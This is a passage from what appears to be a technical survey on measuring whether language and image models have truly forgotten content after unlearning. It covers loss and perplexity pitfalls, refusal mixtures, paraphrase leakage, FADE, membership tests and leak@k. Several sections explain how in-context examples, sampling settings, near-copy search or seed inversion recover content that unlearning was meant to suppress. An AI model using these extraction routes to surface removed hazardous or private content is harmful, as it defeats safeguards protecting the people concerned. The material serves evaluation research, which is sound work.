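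Small changes of meaning were even harder to detect. When people had edited film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict, perplexity scored 0.535, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.045 on pairs of sentences built around antonyms, meaning the model predicted nearly all of these unfamiliar pairs more easily than the familiar ones. Arora and colleagues attribute this to repetition. The second sentence in such a pair copies most of the first, and language models give repeated text a high probability. Adding the phrase "and true is true" five times to ordinary examples had a similar effect.

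These tests compare different texts under a single small model, so part of the result comes from how predictable each text is. Comparing two models on one text probably has the same weakness, because few of a passage's tokens carry its facts. Suppose only five tokens in a 200-token passage depend on knowing the subject. If unlearning raises the loss by 4 nats on each of those five, the average loss rises by 0.1 nats per token. The average rises by just as much if the model knows the facts as well as before but has become slightly worse at the style, adding 0.1 nats to the loss on every token.

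### Choosing the wording

For text, the choice of reference answer can distort a likelihood score much as the choice of coordinates distorts a density.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem in multiple-choice tests. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, and they have to share the probability that the model gives to it. The score of either string alone understates how strongly the model favours the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the shortfall for an answer $\ell$ to a question $x$ as

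$$P_\theta(\mathcal{G}_\ell\mid x)-P_\theta(\ell\mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ contains every string that means the same as $\ell$, and adds this up over all the listed answers. In its illustration, a model picks "puddle" over the correct "whirlpool bath" because other names for the bath have taken some of the probability. This can't change the model's choice if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two answers. A model that has learned to refuse puts most of its probability on unlisted strings, so it will rarely offer that assurance.

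Long passages can vary in many more ways, most of them trivial. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B a 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed how likely it was to produce the next 50 tokens. The probability of the exact text was 0.143. The probability of text within five token edits of the book was at least 0.716, based on the continuations they found.

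With Llama 2 70B, they found 1,606 passages whose exact wording fell below their extraction threshold, a probability of 0.001, but which passed once they counted near-copies. For 1,289 of these, the exact wording had a probability of zero. This can happen because they assumed sampling from only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so one token outside those 40 rules out the whole passage. In one example, the model's version differed from the book by a space after a dash, and the near-copy probability was 0.777. Nobody had tried to make these models forget anything, but an evaluator who looked only at the exact wording in that example would have concluded that the model could not produce a passage it would nearly reproduce most of the time.

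### A lower limit on leakage

Let $S$ be the set of all outputs that give the answer away, in any wording. The probability that one random output belongs to this set is the sampling rate. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs in $S$, and the reference answer $y^*$ is one of them, so

$$P(S\mid x)=\sum_{y\in S}p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;p(y^*\mid x)=e^{-L(y^*)}$$

where $L(y^*)$ is the total loss on the reference answer in nats. A low total loss therefore proves that the content can come out, and gives a minimum for how often. The same holds on average over a whole forget set. Because the exponential function is convex, the average sampling rate is at least $e^{-\bar L}$, where $\bar L$ is the average total loss.

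The bound depends on the total loss over the whole text, but most papers report the loss per token. At a loss of 0.2 nats per token, a 12-token answer has a probability of 0.09, while a 200-token passage has a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁸.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, checked that these scores agree with what a model actually writes. If one output matches the target with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ independent outputs matches it with probability

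$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has probability $p$ of completing a passage word for word in one attempt, its probability of doing so at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Researchers computed $p$ for 250 Wikipedia passages by scoring each one once with Pythia 6.9B, and the formula's predictions matched the results of generating 1,000 continuations per passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the formula to a well-known line about "careless people", which Llama 1 30B completes word for word 35.2% of the time. At that rate, the probability of getting the line at least once in five attempts is 0.89.

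A likelihood score can also reveal content that a quick test of the model's output would miss. Evaluators often have a model pick the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, this method failed to reproduce a training passage because one token in the passage was only the second most likely at its position. Ordinary sampling would have reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

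Showing that a model can produce certain content doesn't prove that it remembers the content, since a good model can sometimes guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of them. For articles written after the training data ended, the rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. A developer who only wants to keep certain content out of the outputs doesn't need to distinguish remembering from guessing. But when a developer claims to have removed knowledge, a low loss on a short, guessable answer doesn't prove that the removal failed.

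### No upper limit

A high total loss on a reference answer puts no upper limit on the rate at which the model samples a correct answer, because that rate sums the probabilities of all correct wordings and the loss covers only one. Suppose a 12-token reference answer has a loss of 3 nats per token after unlearning. The total is 36 nats, so that wording has a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁶ and will almost never be sampled, but a paraphrase may still have a probability of 0.3.

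*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used NPO to make Llama 3.2 1B forget a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU. One reference answer stated that one author "typically writes her books in English". Its score on TOFU's probability measure, which adjusts for answer length, fell from 0.98 to 0.06. A score of 0.06 corresponds to a loss of about 2.8 nats per token. When asked which language the author writes in, the unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

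They argue that, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, any probability that unlearning takes from the reference answer must go to other answers. Much of it goes to answers that already had high probability, which tend to be paraphrases. To test this, they generated many answers from the original model and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the reference. The most likely answers were also the closest. During training with NPO, these answers gained probability while the reference lost it. Afterwards, the unlearned model's answers were considerably closer to the references than those of a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten authors. The retrained model was asked the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain the similarity.

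*ReLearn* (2025) reports a similar effect for single tokens, which it calls a "probability seesaw". When unlearning makes the most likely token less likely, the second most likely token takes its place and may reveal the same information. If the model originally had only one likely token, the probability spreads over random tokens instead. The same rise in loss can therefore come from a model that rewords the secret or from one that no longer reveals it.

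There are too many missing terms to compute them all. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² versions have at most two tokens replaced. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead use a beam search, which builds continuations token by token and keeps only the 20 likeliest at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds gives a useful lower limit on the total. Adding in the probability of every promising continuation that the search dropped gives an upper limit, but in practice this is often too loose to be useful. The method also covers only near-copies of the passage, not a summary of it in other words.

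An evaluator can put an upper limit on the probability of the answer by scoring the refusal instead. If a model gives a complete refusal a probability of 0.999, all wordings of the answer together have a probability of at most 0.001. A very low loss on the refusal is therefore better evidence than a very high loss on the answer. But the limit applies only to that prompt, and Peleg and colleagues found that a rephrased question can still draw out the answer.

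A high loss is most informative when only one exact string, such as a password, would do harm. The set $S$ then has few members, and the loss on the string nearly determines how often the model will produce it after that prompt. The loss still doesn't show whether the model has forgotten the string.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how low a passage's probability can be while still indicating that a model memorised it. They scored 50-token passages from books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, and passages from later books by the same authors, which the model could not have memorised. After they removed quotations of older writing from the later books, the highest probability of any remaining passage was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. They counted passages in the older book as memorised if their probability was above that level. By this standard the model had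 memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts.

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has a total loss of 48 nats, or 0.97 nats per token. At a thousand attempts per second, sampling it would take more than twice the age of the universe on average. The model has still kept a trace of the passage, which a different prompt or a little fine-tuning might strengthen. A passage below the threshold can't be counted as forgotten either, because the test can only provide evidence for memory.

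### A model that refuses 99% of the time

The loss can also rise very little when a model's behaviour has changed almost completely. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, explain why, using an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good image model $p$ and a terrible one $q$, which produces only noise. Now build a third model that uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ the rest of the time. Nearly all its samples are noise, but its log-likelihood on any image is almost as high as that of the good model:

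$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\ge\log p(x)-\log 100$$

It can lose at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats. For small colour pictures, the total log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a loss this small would go unnoticed.

To apply this to unlearning, let $p$ be the original language model and $q$ a model that always refuses. The combined model refuses 99% of the time and otherwise answers exactly as $p$ would. Its total loss on any answer is at most 4.61 nats higher than that of $p$, which works out to at most 0.38 nats per token for a 12-token answer and 0.023 for a 200-token passage. Perplexity on the long passage rises by at most about 2%, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the unlearning had done nothing. The increase on the short answer can reach 47%, which an evaluator might mistake for forgetting even though the combined model still contains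 all of $p$.

If the original model always answered correctly, 128 samples from the combined model would contain at least one correct answer with probability 0.72. The table gives the same calculation for other refusal rates.

| Refusal rate | Largest rise in total loss (nats) | Per token, 12 tokens | Per token, 200 tokens | Chance of an answer in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.19 | 0.012 | over 0.999 |
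| 99% | 4.61 | 0.38 | 0.023 | 0.72 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.12 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 0.77 | 0.046 | 0.013 |

Making the leak ten times rarer adds at most 2.3 nats to the total loss, however long the text is. On a long passage, a safe model and a leaky one can therefore have almost the same loss per token.

### How context brings the old answers back

The 1% is only the starting weight of the original model. Theis and colleagues also work out what happens once the combined model has some context $x$ to go on. The weight of $p$ becomes

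$$\alpha=\sigma\left(\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)-\ln 99\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. They use this to explain why a model that mostly generates noise could still be good at classifying images or filling in missing pixels. A real image fits $p$ so much better than $q$ that $p$ makes nearly all the decisions.

If the context fits both components equally well, $\alpha$ stays at 1%. If it fits $p$ better by 4.6 nats, $\alpha$ rises to 50%, and at 10 nats it reaches 99.6%. A prompt of only 20 tokens provides 10 nats if $p$ predicts each token better by half a nat.

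Putting a few questions with correct answers in the prompt can bring back an unlearned model's original behavior. Suppose the unlearned model is a mixture of the original model, with a weight of 1%, and a component that refuses. If the refusing component gives each answered question a probability a thousand times lower than the original model does, a difference of 6.9 nats, one example raises the original model's weight to 91% and two raise it to 99.99%. The start of a correct answer has the same effect, so most of the rise in loss comes from the first few tokens.

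Other researchers have described language models in similar terms. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, with weights that depend on the prompt. That work is theoretical, but Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a related formula on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed it up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from personas that it doesn't normally adopt, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. With $N$ examples, the log odds followed

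$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{no persona})}=b+\gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

where $b$ reflects the model's starting tendency and the other term reflects the evidence from the examples. The full formula has a further term for steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. As in Theis and colleagues' formula, a starting weight and the evidence add up in log odds, and behaviour can change suddenly when the total crosses zero.

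Because the exponent $1-\delta$ is less than one, each new example counts for less than the one before, whereas equally informative examples would all count the same in a true mixture. An evaluator who relied on the formula from 2015 could therefore underestimate how much context it takes to bring the old answers back. Bigelow and colleagues studied only concepts with two values, and their formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual ones. Their experiments tested personas that training had made unlikely, not facts that someone had tried to erase.

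In a real network, the refusals and the old answers depend on the same weights, not on two separate models with a switch between them, so training a model to refuse may also damage what it knows. A prompt could then make the model willing to answer again, but with the wrong facts. Or the model may refuse whenever it recognises the subject, whatever came before it in the prompt, and examples would then help less than the formula predicts. The limit of 4.61 nats holds however the network works inside, as long as the reference answer has kept at least a hundredth of its original probability.

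## Telling removal from miscalibration, general damage and rewording

A model's loss on text containing a fact rises when the model loses that fact, but it also rises when the model stops using certain words, writes worse about everything, or states the fact in other words. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities can check for most of these other causes with little effort. The most informative check compares the model with one that never saw the data, which developers of large models can rarely afford to train.

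### Words that have become unlikely everywhere

When Shilov and colleagues delete the parameters they set aside for a subject, some of its vocabulary can end up with extremely low probabilities, possibly worse than random guessing. The loss then shoots up, even if the model can still tell which of those words belongs where. To correct for this, they train a bias on the output scores. Each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary gets one number $b_i$, which is added to its score in every context, while the rest of the model stays fixed:

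$$p_b(i\mid x)=\frac{p(i\mid x)\,e^{b_i}}{\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,e^{b_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, two of them organs, and the question is which organ makes bile. The numbers below are invented. In the suppressed model, both organ words have become a thousand times less likely relative to the other two words, in every context. The same is true of the forgetful model, but its scores also no longer distinguish between the two organs. The correction adds $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, to the scores of both organ words.

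| Token | Suppressed | Suppressed, corrected | Forgetful | Forgetful, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liver | 0.018 | 0.901 | 0.018 | 0.487 |
| spleen | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.487 |
| river | 0.589 | 0.029 | 0.579 | 0.016 |
| table | 0.392 | 0.020 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| Loss on "liver" (nats) | 4.02 | 0.10 | 4.02 | 0.72 |

Both models start with the same loss. After the correction, the suppressed model puts almost all its probability on the right answer, while the model that lost the knowledge splits its probability between two organs.

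The bias changes the odds of "liver" against "spleen" by the same factor after every question, so it can't give a model the knowledge of which organ makes bile. Because it can still add information about how common each word is in the forget set, Shilov and colleagues apply the correction to all the models they compare, including those trained on filtered data.

They choose the biases that minimise the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss, so that the correction doesn't improve the forget loss at the expense of ordinary text. This also limits what the check can detect. If a model avoids "liver" only after questions about anatomy, a bias large enough to repair those answers would make the word too likely in all other text. That would raise the retain loss, so the bias wouldn't be chosen. For the same reason, the check would miss a model that refuses only questions about Challenger. If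 the forget loss drops sharply after the correction, much of the rise was miscalibration, but if it stays high, the knowledge may still be there.

### A few tokens carrying the whole rise

In a 1,000-token article, the average loss rises by 0.5 nats whether ten tokens each become 50 nats worse or all thousand become 0.5 nats worse. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model, they therefore plotted the losses of individual tokens as well as checking the average. A long tail of extreme losses would suggest that the method had blocked certain tokens and left the rest of the subject as predictable as before.

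A uniform guess among 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. A model that lacks a fact should usually have a lower loss than that. For example, a model that can't supply Challenger's flight time can still predict that a number comes next, and choosing evenly among 150 numbers gives a loss of 5 nats. A loss of 50 nats on "73" would mean that training had pushed the token's probability far below that of a uniform guess.

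A concentrated rise in loss can be a good sign, though. If a developer wants to remove a single fact, most of the rise should be on the tokens that state it, and a broad rise would suggest damage to the model's writing. The evaluator has to look at which tokens got worse as well as how many. In the invented Challenger example, the refusing model and the forgetful one had the same total loss, but the refusing model's loss rose on "It" and the forgetful model's rose on "73".

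### Damage to everything else

If the loss rises about as much on the retain set as on the forget set, the model has become worse overall. A rise in perplexity from 2 to 100 on the forget set suggests thorough removal only if perplexity on the retain set hasn't risen similarly.

Maini and colleagues saw such damage in what models wrote after unlearning some of TOFU's fictional authors. When asked about one author's future plans, one of these models replied, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

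The damage an evaluator finds depends on which retained knowledge they test. In one experiment by Maini and colleagues, unlearning some invented authors quickly hurt answers about the others, hurt answers about real authors less, and hardly affected answers about world facts. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue in *BLUR* that benchmarks make this mistake by using forget and retain sets that have too little in common. They put a question from each set into the same prompt, such as one about Harry Potter, which the model was meant to forget, and one about another fantasy series. The unlearned models then gave much less of the retained information than when asked the retain question alone. The researchers also replaced some wrong options in ordinary multiple-choice questions with terms from the forget data. The right answers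 stayed the same, but some unlearned models began to answer incorrectly or at random.

Averages over the retain set can also hide damage. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied four unlearning methods to CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. Accuracy on the training pictures the models were supposed to keep was between 94% and 98%, compared with almost 100% for a retrained model. On the kept pictures most prone to being memorised, accuracy was 45% to 81%, compared with 96% for the retrained model.

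When one method removes more and another does less damage, it's hard to say which is better. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, blend the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

They lower $\alpha$ until the blended model does about as well on the retain data as the original, then compare how much removal is left. In one comparison, gradient ascent looked better at removal and NPO better at retention before blending, but NPO was better overall afterward. They conclude that some of the field's apparent progress comes from methods that remove too much or too little. For models trained from scratch, Shilov and colleagues similarly compare the forget loss of checkpoints with the same retain loss.

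In these comparisons, Wang and colleagues measure removal by extraction strength rather than perplexity. Extraction strength depends on how much of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. They had tested several measures by checking whether a model's score before an attack predicted its score afterwards, and extraction strength was the most reliable overall. Perplexity did especially badly when the attack was to read answers from the model's internal activations. On data that the model was supposed to keep, perplexity scores before and after that attack were negatively correlated.

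*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* proves, under certain assumptions, that a model can't forget something from its original training without getting worse on other knowledge. A slight rise in retain loss therefore doesn't refute a claim of removal. Knowledge added by fine-tuning can be removed without this damage by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning. TOFU, where models learn about invented authors by fine-tuning, may therefore make clean removal look easier than it is for knowledge from the original training.

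### Rewording and TOFU's truth ratio

The loss on one reference answer can't reveal whether the model has switched to a paraphrase. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU's truth ratio partly to catch this. For each question, they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers that follow the same template. One paraphrase reads "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the false answers has "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction". The truth ratio compares how likely the model finds them:

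$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ the paraphrase, $\hat a_i$ a false answer and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents adjust for length, so each term is a typical probability per token.

Suppose this typical probability is 0.6 for the paraphrase and averages 0.3 for the false answers. The ratio is 0.5, which means the model favours the true answer. If the model has no information about the answer, the ratio should be around 1. If all the probabilities fall by half, the ratio is still 0.5, so damage that affects true and false answers equally cancels out. The effect of a refusal at the start of the answer mostly cancels out too.

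Forget quality then compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, which in TOFU is the base model fine-tuned only on the authors it should keep. The evaluator calculates both models' truth ratios for every question in the forget set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of ratios and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test didn't detect a difference between the models. Maini and colleagues use 0.05 as the threshold. Others report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, which puts the threshold at about −1.3 and the best possible score at 0.

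In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to unlearn 1% of TOFU from Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality, which is calculated with paraphrased answers, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But the model still reproduced answers word for word, including that one fictitious author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the score was −31.05.

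Li, Wang and colleagues had found a case where unlearning suppressed the original wording but a paraphrase survived. Here, by contrast, the losses on the paraphrases had become similar to those of the retrained model, while the original wording was still very likely. An evaluator who tests only one wording, whether the original or a paraphrase, can therefore be misled.

The example counts slightly less against forget quality than it seems to. A score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model still fails by Maini and colleagues' threshold, and the score would mislead only someone who took the improvement itself as evidence of forgetting. But a model that passes may not have forgotten either, because one percent of TOFU is only 40 questions, which may be too few for the test to detect a real difference.

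### The loss of a model that never learned

A model that was never trained on a fact can still make a reasonable guess. Cho and colleagues asked retrained models for the profession of an invented author's father, then measured the likelihood other models assigned to those guesses. The table shows total losses in nats for three of them. The retrained models differ only in their random seeds. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer some replies over others, and here it often led to refusals.

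| Guess | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | DPO | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
| a dermatologist | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 1,728 |
| an accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing 20 tokens uniformly at random would give a loss of about 235 nats. Losses above 1,600 nats are far worse than random guessing and are not evidence that knowledge was removed more thoroughly. The model treated with gradient ascent repeatedly output the word "narratives".

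An unusually high loss can even reveal the information that unlearning was meant to remove. If unlearning makes a person's true profession far less likely than every other profession, someone who can see the probabilities can identify it as the outlier. Cho and colleagues describe something similar in image models. If a model produces pictures without any particular style only when asked for Van Gogh, a user can infer that its developer tried to remove his style.

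The target is therefore the loss of a retrained model. That loss varies by seed. The first guess in the table has a loss of 1.2 nats with one seed and 6.4 with another. Because of this variation, Maini and colleagues decided not to compare absolute probabilities. A retrained model will also sometimes guess correctly if it gets enough attempts, so the target leak rate is above zero.

*Position* (2026) argues that every claim of unlearning should name the reference model it relies on. If that model has a capability without having seen the forget set, unlearning should not suppress that capability. This standard makes sense for privacy or copyright, where the aim is to undo the influence of particular documents, but it is a poor one for a developer worried about weapons. A reference model retrained without the forget set might still work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry textbooks,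 and an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would be just as dangerous.

### Comparing everything the models might say

Cho and colleagues propose a measure, FADE, that needs no reference answers. It takes samples from the retrained model, with output distribution $p_r$, and from the unlearned model, with distribution $p_u$, and scores all of them under both:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(y\mid x)}{p_u(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right]$$

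Each term is a KL divergence. The first is large if the unlearned model gives little probability to answers the retrained model would give. The second is large if the unlearned model produces text the retrained model almost never would, such as the secret, a refusal or gibberish. For language models, they draw 100 answers per question from each model. They also calculate FADE between models retrained with different seeds, to see how small it can realistically get.

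None of the five methods tested on TOFU came close to that level. DPO and NPO often plateaued far from it. Gradient ascent moved the model further away as training continued, with or without a term that protects the retain set.

They found the same with image models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures in 50 styles, trained other copies without the styles of three painters, and tested four unlearning methods. A separate classifier labelled the style of the generated images. The table gives the figures for Van Gogh.

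| Model | Pictures not classified as Van Gogh | FADE from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 108.2 |
| Retrained with another seed | 99% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

All four methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning, and the same was true for Monet and Picasso. When prompted for a style absent from their training data, the retrained models consistently produced a different, recognisable one. Models unlearned with EDiff or ESD tended to produce pictures with no clear style.

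FADE is a good test of whether unlearning has reproduced retraining, but a much weaker test of whether a capability is gone. A larger distance doesn't mean that more knowledge is left, since a model that refuses every question would score very badly but reveal nothing. FADE can also be low when a model leaks. Suppose an unlearned model behaves exactly like the retrained one, except that it gives the secret answer 1% of the time, and the retrained model's total loss on that answer is 20 nats. FADE is then only about 0.15, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 samples contains the secret. The figures for images are approximate, because they come from the models' denoising errors rather than exact likelihoods.

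### Testing one example at a time

A membership test tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. Naderloui and colleagues' version, RULI, trains many copies of a model. Some learn an example $z$ and then unlearn it, while others never see it. The loss of each copy on $z$ shows what losses to expect in either case. The evaluator then measures the loss $\ell$ of the model under test and calculates

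$$\Psi(z)=\frac{p(\ell\mid z\text{ learned and unlearned})}{p(\ell\mid z\text{ never seen})}$$

These are probabilities of observing a certain loss, not the probabilities a model gives to text. Suppose the copies that unlearned $z$ have losses around 6 nats and the copies that never saw it have losses around 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A loss of 6.2 is then about 15,000 times as likely for a copy that unlearned $z$ as for one that never saw it, but a developer who looked only for a high loss would count it as a success.

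For privacy, RULI uses a second ratio, in which the comparison copies still never see $z$ but go through unlearning on other data. This is closer to the position of an outsider who has only the final model and knows that its developer has unlearned something.

Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on Wikipedia text and made them unlearn seven-token sequences. Using 60 copies for comparison, they could tell unlearned sequences from ones a model had never seen with up to 90% accuracy for Pythia-70m, where guessing would give 50%. NPO and gradient ascent with a retain term both left clear differences.

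They also found that the results depend heavily on the choice of examples. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with a form of gradient ascent, the privacy test identified 7% of randomly chosen unlearned pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It identified 23% of pictures that are especially prone to being memorised when they were unlearned together with ordinary ones. Success at this test shows that unlearning left a detectable mark, but doesn't show that anyone could recover the text or picture.

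### Erased pictures and the noise that rebuilds them

A diffusion model turns a seed of random Gaussian noise into a picture. Researchers can run this process backwards to find a seed that produces a given picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) did this with versions of Stable Diffusion treated with nine methods for removing concepts such as churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. They reasoned that a model without a concept should have no likely seed that produces a good picture of it.

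Every method failed this test. The researchers found seeds that rebuilt the erased pictures well, and the likelihoods of these seeds overlapped with those of seeds for ordinary pictures. They measured how far the likelihoods of the seeds for erased pictures were from those of random noise, and divided this by the same distance for ordinary pictures. A ratio of 1 means no difference between erased and ordinary pictures, and a value in the forties would mean a clear separation. The highest ratio for any method and concept was 2.49.

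Likelihood has the same problem for seeds as for pictures. A seed in this model has 16,384 values. The all-zeros seed has the highest density, with a negative log-likelihood of about 15,060 nats, but it produces a poor picture. Random seeds are nearly always within a few hundred nats of 23,250. The seed for one erased picture of a church was at about 23,050, so it looked much like a random seed.

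However, a likely seed doesn't show how often the model would produce a church from random noise, because a vast number of other seeds are equally likely. The search also starts from the picture it is meant to rebuild, and it may be able to rebuild things the model never learned. When Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small blocks and shuffled them, the model could still roughly reproduce the shuffled picture, though from a less likely seed. The Diffusion Transformer that Li, Lu and colleagues tested could also restore pictures of textures it had never trained on.

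A version of Stable Diffusion trained without pictures of churches would help settle this. If it also had likely seeds for churches, the experiment would show a general ability to rebuild pictures. Rusanovsky and colleagues count this ability as memory too. That makes sense if the worry is what someone with full access could make the model produce, although in this experiment that person already has the picture.

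### When no retrained model exists

Hu and colleagues say comparison with a retrained model is typically impractical for large language models. Retraining is expensive, the original data may be unavailable, and it can be hard to tell which documents a behaviour came from. Wang and colleagues leave out all measures that need a retrained model because such measures are too difficult to compute. RULI needs dozens of trained models, and Naderloui and colleagues say tests of individual examples may be impractical for production-scale language models.

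When retraining isn't feasible, *Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute and reporting which one was used. A developer could train two much smaller models, one with the forget set and one without, and measure the difference in loss. But a larger model may be better at inferring the missing facts from related text, so the small pair can't show exactly what loss the large model should have.

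## How often the content appears when the model is sampled

A low loss on a reference answer proves that the model can produce the content, but a high loss does not establish how often the model produces it in other words. Evaluators can measure that frequency directly by sampling many answers and counting those that reveal the content. The count needs careful interpretation because it depends on how the software picks each token, and because a model that never saw the facts will sometimes guess them.

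### Why a greedy test can miss an answer

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Deployed chatbots usually draw the next token at random, according to the tokens' probabilities. Two settings control how random the draw is. The first is the temperature $T$, which turns a token's probability $p_i$ into

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

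A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. The top-p setting keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.2, and drops the rest.

Suppose someone asks a model how long Challenger's final flight lasted. The model starts its answer with "Unfortunately" 70% of the time and with "It" 30% of the time, and after "It" it always gives the right number. Greedy decoding produces only refusals. At temperature 1 and top-p 1, which excludes no tokens, 30% of the outputs reveal the answer. At temperature 0.2 and top-p 1, only 1.4% do, but 128 attempts have an 84% chance of revealing it at least once. At top-p 0.2 the answer never appears, even at temperature 1, because the probability of "Unfortunately" alone exceeds the 20% threshold, so "It" is excluded.

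Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that, on TOFU, drawing more samples revealed hardly any additional information at temperature 1 with top-p 0.2, but considerably more at temperature 0.2 with top-p 1. A company that hosts a model can fix these settings to make leaks rarer, but anyone who downloads a model can choose their own.

In one example, a model was meant to forget that a practical driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. After the pound sign, it gave the correct first digit a probability of only 0.18. Once it had written the start of the price, the probabilities of the remaining digits rose to 0.86. Sampling a single unlikely token can therefore be enough to leak the whole answer.

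### Counting leaks over repeated attempts

To measure what repeated attempts reveal, Reisizadeh and colleagues define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled outputs:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is output $j$'s score, from 0 to 1, for how much it reveals. If the score can only be 0 or 1 and a question has a leak rate of $p$, the expression above equals $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula that Hayes and colleagues tested for memorised passages.

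The evaluator doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate leak@k from $n$ samples, of which $c$ leak. The estimator is

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no leak. With 10 samples, 2 leaks and $k=3$, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain no leak, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120 = 0.53$. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.49. The estimator is correct on average, but this shortcut is too low on average because the formula curves downwards in $p$. For graded scores, the evaluator takes the highest score in each group and averages over the groups. For example, four outputs scoring 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 form six pairs, and the average of their highest scores is 0.7.

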